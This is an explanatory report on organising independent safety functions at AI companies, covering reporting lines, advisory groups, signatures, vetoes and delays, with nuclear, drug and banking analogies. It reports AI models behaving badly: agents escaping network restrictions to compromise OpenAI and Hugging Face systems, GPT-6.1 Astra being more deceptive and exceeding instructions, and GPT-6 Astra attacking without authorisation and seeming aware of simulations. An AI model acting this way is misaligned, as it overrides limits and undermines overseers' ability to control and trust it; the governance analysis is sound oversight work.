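# How an AI company can organise an independent safety function: reporting lines, boards and the power to hold a release

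## What an independent safety function is and why a company would want one

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

An AI company's safety function is the group whose job is to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. It can be a few researchers who advise the product team, a department with its own executive, or staff who report to the board of directors. The function is independent to the extent that the people who want a release cannot dictate its findings or punish its staff for them.

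An independent safety team can write whatever it believes and still lack the authority to delay anything, so the company can carry on despite its warnings. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that people need before they can control an AI system in practice: information, authority, independence and time.

### From a trained model to a public release

A developer does not yet know everything a newly trained model can do. Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone aiming for them, so staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs a set of evaluations on its most capable models before release. It also considers slower evidence, such as consultations with specialists, tests by outside firms and red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI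 treats one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and techniques may later reveal more.

Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who build a model often run the evaluations during training, while a separate team may test the finished model with prompts the builders cannot see.

OpenAI then writes up the findings in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details when a model launches, for example in a document called a system card. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

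The company then decides whether to release the model to users. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

Someone who thinks the decision is wrong needs a way to appeal to a person or body that can change it. At OpenAI, that is the board and its committee, because nobody else in this chain stands above leadership, but a junior employee may find them hard to reach. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. If the engineer can only raise the concern through the research lead, the engineer has no practical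 way to appeal.

A release is also the last of many decisions, potentially hundreds according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Earlier decisions include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A safety function that first sees a model in launch week has to judge evidence that other people selected.

### The conflict of interest

The people who gain from an early release usually control the staff who might delay it. A chief executive is responsible for revenue and competitive position, and a product head has a launch date to meet. They often also decide whom to hire for safety work, what those staff examine and how much to pay them.

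Schuett describes how commercial pressure can weaken a safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and their checks may become a formality. This can happen even if nobody lies, because researchers in a hurry to ship can play down a worrying result without noticing.

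Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered into agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that is committed years ahead. A company with bills this large loses a lot of money every month that a finished model earns nothing.

Executives still have reasons to accept a body that can get in their way. An accident can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The law in California and the European Union now requires the largest developers to document how they assess and reduce severe risks. Timing also matters, because executives who sincerely want to be careful well before a launch can expect to feel differently in the week of the launch. Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by deciding in advance how far prices must fall before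 trading stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people wrote this rule while everyone was calm.

One objection to an independent safety function is that extra checks slow the company's work. Another is that senior managers can gain control over the people doing the checks. A third is that a company that pauses alone may lose its place to competitors without making the world any safer. This third objection is strong against a long pause by a single company, but much weaker against holding one faulty model for two weeks while engineers repair it.

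### The parts of a company and what a reporting line controls

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board oversees management, can replace the chief executive and can block a strategic decision. It leaves detailed work to committees of a few directors each. An audit committee receives the auditors' reports, and a risk committee, if there is one, monitors the company's main risks. The chief executive runs the company day to day with the help of other executives, such as a chief technology officer. Below them, line managers direct the teams, such as a research lead in charge of one model at an AI company.

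The board formally outranks everyone else who works on a release, but most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. After an outcry inside and outside the company, several of the directors had to resign. Schuett warns that many details of the case remained private, and doubts that anyone can tell whether better internal checks would have changed the outcome. The case does show that it can matter a great deal whether a board trusts what executives tell it.

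A reporting line links a person to the manager who sets their tasks and pay and decides whether they keep their job. That manager chooses which models the person examines and how long they get, approves new hires, and writes the assessment that decides a promotion. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a release to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going ahead.

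Reporting lines can be hard to see from outside. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI had not previously named that executive. To understand the reporting lines, outsiders would also need to know who sets the head of safety's tasks and pay, and who can dismiss the holder of that post.

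### The three lines model

Most listed companies, and nearly all banks, use the three lines model to divide their risk work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could apply it. The risk that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon can serve as an example.

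The first line builds the product and manages its risks. In an AI company, this is the job of the research leads, and the executive in charge of research or product development has final responsibility. For the weapons risk, a research lead would test the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, retrain it on selected data and limit who can use it.

The second line supports and challenges the first. It includes the lawyers and a risk management team under a chief risk officer, the senior executive who oversees a company's risks without running the business that creates them. A risk manager might find a biosecurity specialist to help the research lead, then ask why the tests covered only well-known viruses.

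Internal auditors form the third line. They work independently of management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. They mainly check whether the other two lines are doing their work, so an auditor would sit in on the meeting about the test results, interview the research lead and the risk manager, and read the documents. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report.

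In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, which concerns internal audit alone, is a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured perceptions.

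Critics of the model, many of them writing about banks, say some second-line staff are too close to the profit-makers and come to share their appetite for risk, or lack the skill to challenge them. These staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett also quotes a complaint from earlier work that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

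AI companies would also find the second line hard to staff. Schuett advises against giving the role to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. But few people understand both AI and risk management, and a risk department without AI expertise would have the weakness that the critics found in banks.

The three lines model also leaves open who can stop a release. The second line challenges and the third line reports. Schuett places legal teams in the second line only if they advise and cannot make decisions. A company that wants its safety staff to be able to delay a launch has to give them that power separately.

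### Three tests of independence

Three tests, which NASA applies to the teams that check its software, help to describe how independent a checking team is.

- Technical independence: the team has its own methods and staff. In an AI company it designs its own evaluations, because a team that reruns the builders' tests inherits their blind spots.
- Managerial independence: the team has its own managers, outside the project under review, who decide what to examine and when to report it.
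- Financial independence: the team has its own budget, which the project cannot cut. For AI evaluations the budget has to include computing time, since the research and product teams want the same chips.

A team can be independent in one respect but not another. Expert evaluators whose manager reports to the head of product have technical independence but no managerial independence. An outside testing firm has its own staff and managers, but its income may depend on a developer that can decline to renew the contract.

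Distance from the company also has drawbacks. The people who built a model know it best, and Schuett points out that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive research with them, and that an audit usually covers a single point in time.

### Two kinds of speed

Speed also needs a definition. It can mean the time from a warning to a binding decision or the delay that a procedure adds to a release that was safe anyway, and the same procedure can be fast by one measure and slow by the other.

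Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The incident involved internal use, not a release. The delay came from difficulty understanding the warning rather than disagreement about it, so a reporting line to the board would not have helped until somebody knew what to report.

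An example with invented numbers illustrates the second measure. Suppose a company releases twenty models and updates in a year, one of them has a serious fault, and a safety review adds ten days to each release. To catch the faulty one, the company delays the nineteen safe releases by a total of 190 days. That delay isn't worthwhile if the fault only makes a chatbot rude, but it is well worth it if the fault is that a model can break into hospital networks.

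If any engineer can stop a launch, a warning gets a binding answer within minutes, but the rule may delay many harmless models. A committee that meets monthly and acts only on complaints would delay few safe releases but could leave a warning unanswered for four weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build and how long they take to check. Those figures would show whether checking keeps up with development, but not how long a particular warning goes unanswered.

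### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common features it lists include a schedule for evaluations, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight.

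OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. The company will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

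OpenAI wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The severe harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough protection. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees material changes to the framework, and OpenAI promises to publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

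People have to judge whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. Two honest experts could interpret the same test results differently, and the outcome may then depend on whose interpretation the company accepts.

### The main designs

A company can combine several of the following designs. They differ in whom the safety staff answer to and whether those staff can stop a release or only advise against it.

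1. Safety teams and advisory groups inside management, which make recommendations to the executives.
2. A safety chief who reports to the chief executive.
3. A risk chief who reports to the chief executive and also to the board.
4. A technical authority, meaning a body outside the project that owns the safety requirements and alone can grant exceptions to them, with a budget of its own.
5. A board committee that can delay a release.
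6. A separate board or trust above the company.
7. Internal auditors, together with embedded assessors: outside evaluators who work inside the developer with access to its systems and staff.

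## How a release can be held: signatures, delays, vetoes and overrides

Two safety chiefs with the same title and manager can have very different powers over a launch. One might send the chief executive a memo that nobody has to read before the model ships, while the other must sign a form before engineers can make the model available.

The table sets out five powers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

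| Power | What triggers it | If the safety staff stay silent | Who can override it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A request from management, or a worry | The model ships | Any manager who can approve the launch | Whatever the staff wrote down |
| Advice that management must answer in writing | A decision on an agreed list | The model ships | Management, once it gives reasons | The advice and the reasons for rejecting it |
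| Time-limited delay | A warning sign or a reasonable doubt | The model ships | A higher body named in advance, or nobody until time runs out | Who called the delay, why, and how it ended |
| Required signature | Every release | The model does not ship | Anyone whom the rules allow to sign instead | The signed or refused form and the evidence behind it |
| Veto | A finding that the model fails an agreed condition | The model ships | Nobody in management, though perhaps the board | The refusal, the reasons and any appeal |

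Management can override a refused signature but not a veto. However, a veto works only if its holder notices the problem and acts. If that person is ill or never hears about the launch, the model is released. A required signature protects against both, because the release can't go ahead without it. A company can easily lose this protection, for example by treating a form as approved if nobody objects within five days.

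### Advice

Getting advice from a safety group takes little time or money, and it leaves executives responsible for the release decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. Such advice has little effect if only the executives who want the launch see it.

Publishing the safety group's advice helps. In Sweden, a council of senior judges reviews whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the judges cannot stop the bill, but the government publishes their opinion with it, so everyone can see when a bill goes ahead against their advice. An AI company could likewise publish its safety group's recommendation in the system card.

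That would not help with models that only the company's own staff use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that companies have become more open about public releases, but that outsiders know far less about how they decide on internal use. Some of the researchers it cites suspect that many companies have hardly any rules for internal use. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, so outsiders may know least about decisions on the most capable models.

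### Advice that management must answer

Under Licence Condition 13, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires every company with a nuclear site licence to have a nuclear safety committee. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* includes the condition and explains how inspectors should check it. The committee must have at least seven members. Five members, including at least one who is independent of the company, must attend each meeting. The company's employees, directors and consultants don't count as independent. ONR can refuse a member it considers unsuitable.

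The committee cannot block anything. Inspectors check that companies do not ask it to approve proposals, because ONR thinks this could undermine its advisory role. The committee can still advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it.

A company that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. It also records its reasons in the minutes of the board or management meeting and sends them to the committee's chair, who informs the members. ONR separately receives a full record of each committee meeting within 14 days, so if the company did not report a rejection, an inspector could still find the advice in that record and ask what happened to it. Licence Condition 13 does not itself require the company to wait for ONR's reply before going ahead.

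Companies have to tell ONR that they have rejected the committee's advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. They can reject lesser points without telling ONR, so whoever sorts the committee's remarks into advice and lesser points has a good deal of influence over what ONR learns.

Urgent safety proposals follow a separate route, in which the company consults as many members as it can reach, then takes the matter to a full meeting as soon as possible. ONR approves these arrangements in advance and forbids companies to use them for operational or commercial convenience. An AI company would need the urgent route because it may have to ship a repair for a dangerous fault within hours. It would also need the restriction, because its executives could otherwise treat a competitor's launch as an emergency.

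Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Commission already expects AI companies to explain in their model reports why they are deploying a model. But a company can give good reasons for going ahead and still leave out the strongest objection. The British rule prevents this by making the company respond to the specific advice it rejected.

The same gap affects safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can create a false sense of safety when nobody can list all the hazards of a new technology. If the company included its experts' written objections and its own replies in the safety case, readers could at least see where the experts disagreed.

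### Delays

A delay gives safety staff time to investigate a model that they can't yet prove is dangerous. On a Toyota production line, any worker can stop production by pulling a rope called the andon cord. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish the worker for it. Workers on offshore oil rigs and in nuclear plants have a similar power, called stop-work authority.

When any worker on a production line can stop it, the person who sees a fault can act at once, without first persuading a supervisor who has a production target to meet. An evaluator at an AI company is in much the same position, although a false alarm could be more expensive because customers may be waiting for the model and a competitor may launch first. One compromise would let any evaluator stop a release for 48 hours, after which only the head of safety could extend the stop.

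Such a rule also has to specify what happens if the 48 hours run out without a decision. If the model then ships, staff can't stall a launch indefinitely, but an executive who dislikes the warning only has to wait for the deadline. If the model stays on hold, the executive has a reason to deal with the problem, but a weak objection could delay a good product for weeks.

It often works better to end a hold on a condition than on a date. The company might hold the model until engineers repair a fault and another team fails to reproduce it. OpenAI's board committee, for instance, can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. The condition should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether the engineers have met it. If the condition is "until we are comfortable", the engineers don't know what they have to achieve, and an impatient executive can easily declare the matter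 closed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend giving an outside supervisor the power to order a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. They also recommend a fast right of appeal and a rule on how much evidence a stop requires. That rule is difficult to write because the supervisor will interrupt a lot of safe work if a faint suspicion is enough, but dangerous models will be released during the investigation if it needs something close to proof.

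### Signatures

In the United States, a drug manufacturer's quality control unit must review and approve all of a batch's production records before the company releases the batch for sale (eCFR, *§ 211.192 Production record review*). Under eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the unit can also approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes under contract.

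If the records contain an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate, even if the batch has already left the factory. It must also check other batches that may have the same problem, and write up the investigation and its conclusions. By the same logic, an AI company that found a fault in one model would also check earlier models that shared its training data.

Well before the final signature, the unit approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's strength and purity, so a manager can't get a bad batch through by quietly loosening the standard. The unit must also have adequate laboratories available. An equivalent safety function at an AI company would approve the test plan and the pass mark as well as the results, and would have enough computing power to run the tests.

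Neither section gives a plant manager a way to release a batch that the unit has rejected, so on paper the signature is almost a veto. But the sections don't cover who hires the unit's head or sets that person's pay, so a determined manager might still find a more agreeable head.

European Union law requires a medicine manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, an individual who certifies each batch before it goes on sale. Signing personally gives that individual more reason to read the file than if a department approved the batch collectively.

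The drug rules fit AI imperfectly. A chemist can check whether a tablet contains the right dose, and most batches of a medicine are meant to be identical. A new AI model has no comparable specification, so whoever signs its release has to judge both whether the model passed its tests and whether those tests were good enough.

The American rules for nuclear plants apply the same idea earlier in the work. *Appendix B to Part 50*, a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows for mandatory hold points, where work stops until a designated representative has inspected it and agreed that it can continue. This makes sense for a weld that builders are about to cover with concrete, because nobody can inspect it afterwards. An AI company could put hold points before a large training run and before its staff start to use a model.

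Nuclear builders also mark parts with tags or stamps to show which ones have passed inspection, so that nobody installs an untested part by accident. An AI company could build a similar check into the software that makes models available to users, so that it loads only models with a recorded approval.

The regulation lets staff accept, reject, repair or rework parts that fail inspection, as long as they follow a documented procedure. Inspection records must identify the inspector, the result and any action taken on the fault, so any exception can be traced. A signature rule with no procedure for exceptions may tempt people to bypass it when a deadline is near.

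The nuclear regulation has more provisions than the two drug sections for protecting the people who check. Its first criterion requires quality staff to have direct access to the managers they need and to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". But it gives them fairly modest powers, mainly to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that others carry them out. A signer at an AI company would need both the drug inspector's right to refuse and the nuclear inspector's protection from pressure to meet a launch date. Without that protection, a signer could have full authority to refuse a release but lose a bonus for delaying it past the end of the quarter.

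The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed a shorter alternative set of quality rules in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 draft. Builders could choose these rules if they copied an existing plant and left its safety equipment unchanged. Independent assessment teams would still have "freedom from line management", but the shorter rules omit the wording about cost and schedule. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026), which advises the NRC, reviewed the draft in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It found the shorter rules adequate for copied plants and suggested that the NRC reconsider whether to limit them to such plants.

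An AI company could also require a less demanding sign-off for a small update to a model that has run without trouble for months. A new generation of models, by contrast, resembles the first plant of its kind, because nobody has experience of operating it. The company would have to show by testing that an update has only a small effect on the model's behaviour, since a modest amount of extra training can sometimes change that behaviour in unexpected ways.

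### Vetoes

A required signature becomes a veto when no manager can sign instead or replace the signer. To judge whether an outside supervisor is independent, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. The same questions apply to a safety chief. If the chief executive can dismiss the safety chief and quickly appoint a successor who will sign, the chief executive can still override a refusal, though with difficulty.

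The veto can still allow an appeal. If the board can reverse the veto, the company does not depend on one person's judgement, and the executives who want the launch cannot reverse it themselves.

People who hold a veto have incentives that do not always favour good decisions. They can expect blame for an accident but very little credit for a useful product that arrives a month earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A company can limit the problem by tying the veto to published conditions, such as the severe harms in its safety framework, so that nobody uses it over minor faults like a chatbot's irritating tone. The company can also review refusals as carefully as approvals.

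A veto over releases does not restrict internal use. A company could refuse to sell a model because the model can break into computer networks, then let it write code on the company's own servers for months. If the danger comes from the model's behaviour rather than from malicious customers, the veto has to cover internal use as well.

### A named owner and a record of challenges

Most of these powers depend on someone writing down what happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, in their October 2026 paper, that each important decision should have a named owner and a record that people create before they act on it. The record covers five things:

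1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
3. who decided
4. whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision
5. what happened afterwards.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 12 March. On 3 March, a biologist on the evaluation team writes that the tests covered only well-known toxins. The record would contain that objection, the reply, the name of the executive who made the decision, and whether the executive accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. If the company makes the model's weights public, the record would also show that the release cannot be reversed, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them.

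The timing of the challenge matters because objections that staff write up after the launch show that somebody disagreed, but not that the disagreement could have changed anything. The proposal also covers the decisions that lead up to a release.

A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary with the name of the decision's owner and whether anyone challenged the decision. Challengers' names would stay private so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it later, but an executive who overrode a warning would be named. The company could withhold sensitive details but would have to give a reason and a time limit.

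After a serious accident, reviewers would examine how the owner made the decision, not only how it turned out. They would check whether the staff had disclosed the evidence and stated their uncertainty, whether the owner had answered the warning in writing, and whether anyone had punished the critic. This gives some protection to executives who made a reasonable decision but were unlucky, and gives all executives a reason to answer objections properly.

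Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply a similar discipline to AI agents that keep working after someone sets them up. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose and only the permissions needed for that purpose. It would also have an expiry date and stop after that date unless someone renewed it, so a forgotten agent would not keep running indefinitely.

The paper asks companies to support claims about their controls with a named person, a date, a number and a way to stop a release, so that the claims can be checked. The number might be how many decisions changed after a challenge. Someone must have used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, and if neither has happened, the company should say so.

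A company can start publishing this information on its own, without slowing its work. Nobody has yet shown that doing so would make releases safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish this, and they offer their fifty historical examples as illustrations rather than evidence. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. Employees who expect a court to read their recorded objections may phrase them more cautiously or raise them in conversation instead.

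### The problem of the unused veto

Sceptics can fairly object that a formal veto is often unusable in practice. A safety chief who blocks a flagship product may be able to do so only once, and everyone at the company knows it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA later said its powers also needed strengthening, so reluctance to use them may be only part of the explanation.

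A veto can have an effect even if nobody uses it. Bank supervisors usually get their way with questions and warnings because the bank knows that an order could follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues say supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for each use of the strongest, though they give no data for that figure. In an AI company, a research lead who expects a refusal may fix the model before asking for the signature. A company may therefore record no vetoes either because the veto works well or because nobody dares to use it.

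A high count is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the safety staff are alert or that the teams before them keep submitting poor work.

For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. Suppose evaluators raise forty challenges in a year. Twelve lead to further tests or better safeguards, two postpone a launch and none ends in a veto. The evaluators clearly have influence, although someone looking only at vetoes would conclude that they have none. If the original plan had gone ahead after all forty challenges, the company would need to explain why.

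This is a better measure, but managers could inflate it by accepting many trivial corrections while rejecting the one serious objection. It also leaves out cases where a research lead fixes a model before anyone objects. The record should therefore include how serious each challenge was and what changed as a result. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a finished model can be stopped, but outsiders would need such a record to learn whether safety staff used a binding power or executives took their advice.

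Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the supervisor's decisions not to act to be recorded and later reviewed. A safety chief who considered a veto and decided against it would have to write down why. That would make it harder for a power to go unused for years without anyone asking about it.

A company can test its power to hold a release before it has a dangerous model. It could schedule a rehearsal in which the safety chief refuses to sign for a harmless test model while outside observers watch. They would check whether the release software blocks the model, how long the refusal takes to reach the engineers, and whether anyone can bypass the block with an administrator password. A rehearsal can't reproduce the pressure of a real launch with a lot of money at stake, so it is a better test of the software and procedures than of how people would act under that pressure.

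## Safety teams and advisory groups inside management

Most large AI developers keep their safety staff in the research or product organisation. They test the models and pass their findings to a group of senior employees, who advise the executives in charge of the release. The safety staff work close to the engineers who train the models, so they can notice problems early. But the executives whose plans they check also control their budgets and jobs.

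### A case before OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, according to the entry for *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The group now follows the procedure in version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

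A new model that might help someone with only basic scientific training make a known biological weapon would be over the framework's High threshold for biology. The procedure covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as major new agents that only its own staff use. If it is unclear whether the procedure covers a model, the group decides.

Staff first run automated tests and compare the results with scores, set in advance, that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report.

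The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or that it hasn't and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a session with outside biologists. A borderline score is a good reason to ask for a deep dive, because automated tests only approximate the real danger.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard and say how well that safeguard works. For example, a user might disguise a question to get past the model's training to refuse, and staff might describe a second system that monitors conversations and blocks suspicious accounts. Staff also estimate the remaining risk and acknowledge any weaknesses in the evidence.

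The group then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes stronger ones. It might suggest offering the model only to customers whose identity the company has checked. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the advisers also have to consider the effect on the business.

They also consider what other companies have released. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

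The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision, but unless it does, the company could release the model even if the group finds the biology safeguards too weak.

### How independent the group is

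OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. Short terms bring in new people, but they also let an executive who finds a member difficult wait for the term to end instead of dismissing that member.

The members, all company leaders, may ask independent experts for an opinion but don't have to. The British nuclear safety committees, by contrast, cannot meet without an independent member.

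Record-keeping also gives the group some protection. OpenAI documents the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasons. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details, so an executive who overrules the group has to expect colleagues to find out. But the procedure doesn't require leadership to answer the group's objections one by one.

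The procedure is designed to be quick. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards the group has already examined, and the group can fast-track a report if a severe risk develops suddenly.

Astra was a harder test of the procedure because it reached the Critical threshold. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, says the company never added such a standard to the framework. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and, in the group's view, improvised its safeguards.

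OpenAI had paused some training and evaluation work beforehand, and it described safeguards for Astra in its announcement of 1 September. These were requirements, but OpenAI set them when the model was nearly ready and the pressure to find them sufficient was greatest.

### Similar groups at other developers

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks on 65 criteria, including some on how each company governs risk. They note that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. Holding a company to account is difficult if its framework leaves unclear who makes the decisions.

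Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, when a model reaches a warning level, the plan for dealing with it goes for approval to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These councils approve plans rather than just advise on them, but the framework doesn't specify which of them must agree.

Microsoft's framework from the same month gives the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include a case that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Delegation saves time, but outsiders may not know how senior the approver was.

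G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, created a Frontier AI Governance Board in its 2025 framework. The board is a management committee made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of those jobs involves selling models, so the members have less to gain from a launch than a product executive would, but they still work for the company.

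### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

NPR traced the concern about the model to OpenAI's own researchers, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it in public. The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

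It is less clear who made the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI as a whole. The framework gave the choice to the chief executive or a delegate. Jain may have recommended the stop, or leadership may have delegated the decision to her.

The reason for the stop is notable because the framework's thresholds measure only what a model can do. Honesty comes in later, as part of the case for the safeguards. One way to show that a dangerous model will not cause severe harm on its own is to show that it hardly ever deceives or schemes. Bad results on alignment tests would undermine that argument, even if the model were no more capable than the previous one.

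The harm to OpenAI was mostly commercial. It lost a launch on the eve of DevDay, its conference for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson does not estimate the loss in dollars. OpenAI could still use the work, since it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety. Jackson argues instead that a private company should not be making the decision at all, because its competitors may be less careful and it has strong financial reasons to be less careful itself.

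The case is good evidence that safety staff inside management can find a serious fault before release and that executives will sometimes make a real sacrifice to deal with it. But OpenAI made this decision under unusual scrutiny. A month earlier, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Executives might weigh the same test results differently under less scrutiny.

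On the day OpenAI shelved the successor to GPT-6 Astra, a model it did release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. However, one of the institute's researchers said the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

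### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face incident involved a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The table lists the main decisions and is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The tests continued, and the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand what the team had seen |
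| 27 June | A security tool alerted on-call staff, who traced suspicious activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | The on-call staff judged that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after agents had overloaded an internal service | The team repaired and later rebuilt the service |
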